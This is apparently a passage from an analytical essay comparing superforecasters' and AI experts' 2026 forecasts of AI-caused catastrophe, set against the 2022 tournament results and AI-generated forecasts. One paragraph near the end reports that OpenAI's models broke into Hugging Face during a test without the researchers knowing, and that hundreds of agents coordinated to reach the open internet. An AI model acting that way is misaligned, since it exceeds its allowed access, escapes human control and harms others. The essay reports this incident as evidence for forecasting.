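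The superforecasters now expect some nearer milestones sooner than the experts do. One question asked about METR's time horizons, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI can complete at a given success rate. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. For the end of 2026, the superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the experts' was 3.4. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

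The groups also nearly agreed about how much AI would change society by 2040. They used a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching at least 9, and superforecasters gave it 31.5%. Some panellists had answered the same question nine months earlier. Among them, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

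If the disagreement over AI risk were mainly about arrival, it should have almost disappeared by now.

### The catastrophe forecasts

In its next round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. It used nearly the same definition as the tournament but specified that AI must cause the deaths directly. The Greek news site Insider.gr gives both groups' medians in a September 2026 article relaying one from Bloomberg.

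| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters, 2026 | Experts, 2026 | Ratio, 2026 | Ratio, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 | 35 |
| By 2050 | 0.88% | 2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| By 2100 | 2.4% | 5% | 2.1 | 5.6 |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians for 2100 has shrunk from almost 10 percentage points to 2.6. The experts' median fell from 12% to 5%, while the superforecasters' rose from 2.13% to 2.4%. On a log scale, the fall in the experts' median accounts for about 88% of the narrowing. But the superforecasters' figure for 2030 rose tenfold, even though half of the period had passed without a catastrophe.

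The gap narrowed as the two groups' forecasts of AGI converged, which fits the arrival account, but expecting AGI sooner evidently did not make the superforecasters much more afraid of it. Under that account, they should have become much more worried. As a rough calculation, multiplying the years from their median date to 2100 by 80% gives about 42 expected years with AGI this century, up from about 26 on the Bostrom question in 2022. If each of those years carried the same risk, their estimate of catastrophe should have risen from 2.13% to about 3.5%. It rose by less than a fifth of that increase, though differences in definition could account for some of the shortfall.

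Greater doubt that advanced AI will arrive doesn't easily explain why the experts' median fell, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the LEAP experts' forecasts for a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, their median for a catastrophe by 2100 was 10%, lower than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without assuming rapid progress. The LEAP experts therefore seem less worried about what very advanced AI would do once it arrives.

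The change of panel is the most likely reason for the fall. LEAP recruited its experts more widely than the tournament did and asked for far less of their time, so it probably attracted fewer people who were already worried. The word "directly" may also explain some of the fall, since it could exclude a war or epidemic in which AI was only a contributing cause. Events may have reassured some experts too, but the published medians don't show how much of the fall came from experts changing their minds rather than from the panels having different members.

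The comparison with 2022 therefore doesn't show that the original participants have come to agree. The gap within the 2026 panel is more useful because both groups answered the same questions at about the same time. The experts thought a catastrophe was about twice as likely as the superforecasters did. Forecasts of AGI's arrival explain none of that difference, since both groups gave AGI the same chance of arriving before 2100 and the superforecasters expected it slightly earlier.

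LEAP's question was about catastrophe rather than extinction, and in 2022 the groups' estimates of the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction also differed by a factor of 1.4. If they still do, the 2026 gap on extinction would be a factor of about 3, compared with 8 in the tournament. That is a guess, and sampling and rounding matter a good deal when two medians differ by only a factor of 2 or 3.

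### If progress is rapid

LEAP also asked the panel to assume particular rates of progress, which is a more direct test of the arrival account. How soon very capable AI arrives clearly matters to how worried the experts are. In the institute's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. The median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in that scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Experts also attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow scenario and about 67% in the rapid one.

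Experts and superforecasters may still disagree when they assume the same rate of progress. Insider.gr reports that the odds from "both groups" roughly doubled under rapid progress, which matches the published rise from 5% to 10% for experts. The article had just mentioned pessimists and optimists, so the other group may not be the superforecasters. If it is, their estimate would rise from 2.4% to about 5%. The experts' estimate would still be about twice as high, and the difference in percentage points would roughly double.

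Another check doesn't depend on that ambiguous phrase. Suppose the superforecasters agreed with the experts about the risk in each scenario, 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and differed only on how likely rapid progress was. If these are the only two scenarios, the experts' overall 5% implies a 37.5% chance of rapid progress (0.625 × 2% + 0.375 × 10% = 5%). The superforecasters' overall 2.4% would imply only a 5% chance, which is hard to believe because they expect AGI and longer time horizons at least as soon as the experts do.

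LEAP also had a moderate scenario, so the 37.5% is only illustrative. Using the panel's published probabilities for each scenario instead would also be a problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that panellists forecast what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match, and the institute reported that share as a probability. A panellist who was certain of moderate progress, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would appear to give rapid progress a 20% chance.

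The post's other objection is that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI. If so, the 2% is not the risk in a world without advanced AI, and the fivefold difference between scenarios understates how much the risk depends on whether advanced AI arrives. But neither objection removes the gap between experts and superforecasters who assume the same scenario.

Forecasts of disease deaths hint that the superforecasters expect AI to change less in general than the experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the June and July 2026 round, the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, but 500,000 if it is rapid. The superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but the difference was smaller.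 Many panellists doubted that new treatments would help quickly, because poverty and weak health systems keep patients from getting existing ones. The sceptics made a similar argument about extinction, that the world limits what a clever machine can do.

LEAP's experts were fairly cautious about growth. Even with rapid progress, they expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, and gave only a one in ten chance of 10% or more. Few of them would therefore expect the 15% growth that the postmortem survey used to define transformative AI. This is another sign that they expect less dramatic change than some tournament participants did.

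### Small disasters and large ones

Superforecasters think AI will probably cause serious harm. In LEAP, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the median expert. Panellists most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

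| By 2050 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | 70% | 62% |
| AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | 0.88% | 2% |
| Second figure divided by the first | 1.3% | 3.2% |

Any catastrophe would also count as serious harm, so the last row is a rough estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2050, given serious harm. The experts' figure is about 2.5 times the superforecasters', and this difference accounts for the entire gap for 2050. Similarly, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument accepted costly failures but doubted that humanity would lose control.

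One possible reason, based on the panel's written answers, is that some forecasters expected early disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But restricting one release is much easier than containing a disaster, so the groups may still disagree about whether government action would be enough.

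All these answers predate some relevant news. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, though this didn't count as a restriction on release because the models were already out. In late July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers running it knowing. Investigators later described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Unlike a test score, such an incident bears on whether people can control advanced AI. It might change superforecasters' forecasts more than another year of progress would, or they might see it as one more harmful failure that people caught in time.

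### Forecasts made by AI

Tetlock is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project in which AI systems forecast the chance of disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the loss of 10% of the world's population. Tim Harford reports in a September 2026 *Financial Times* column that these systems put the chance of an AI catastrophe of the largest size at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

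Those upper limits are compatible with both LEAP groups' medians for 2050, 0.88% and 2%, so they don't help to decide between them. AI forecasters are also currently a poor tool for separating the chance that advanced AI arrives from the risk once it does. According to Astral Codex Ten, they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions but, like humans, have underestimated AI progress. When the institute tested them on conditional questions about a year before the post, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the institute say that telling an AI forecaster to assume AGI will come soon doesn't work, because the forecaster raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow.

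The smaller disasters the project covers may be more useful. As Harford notes, people can observe losses of money or lives on that scale, and we may learn something about larger risks from them. If AI incidents become more frequent and deadlier, they would test the superforecasters' belief that serious harm rarely grows into catastrophe. A long run of small incidents would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that people had learned to contain failures or that no system had yet been capable of a large one.
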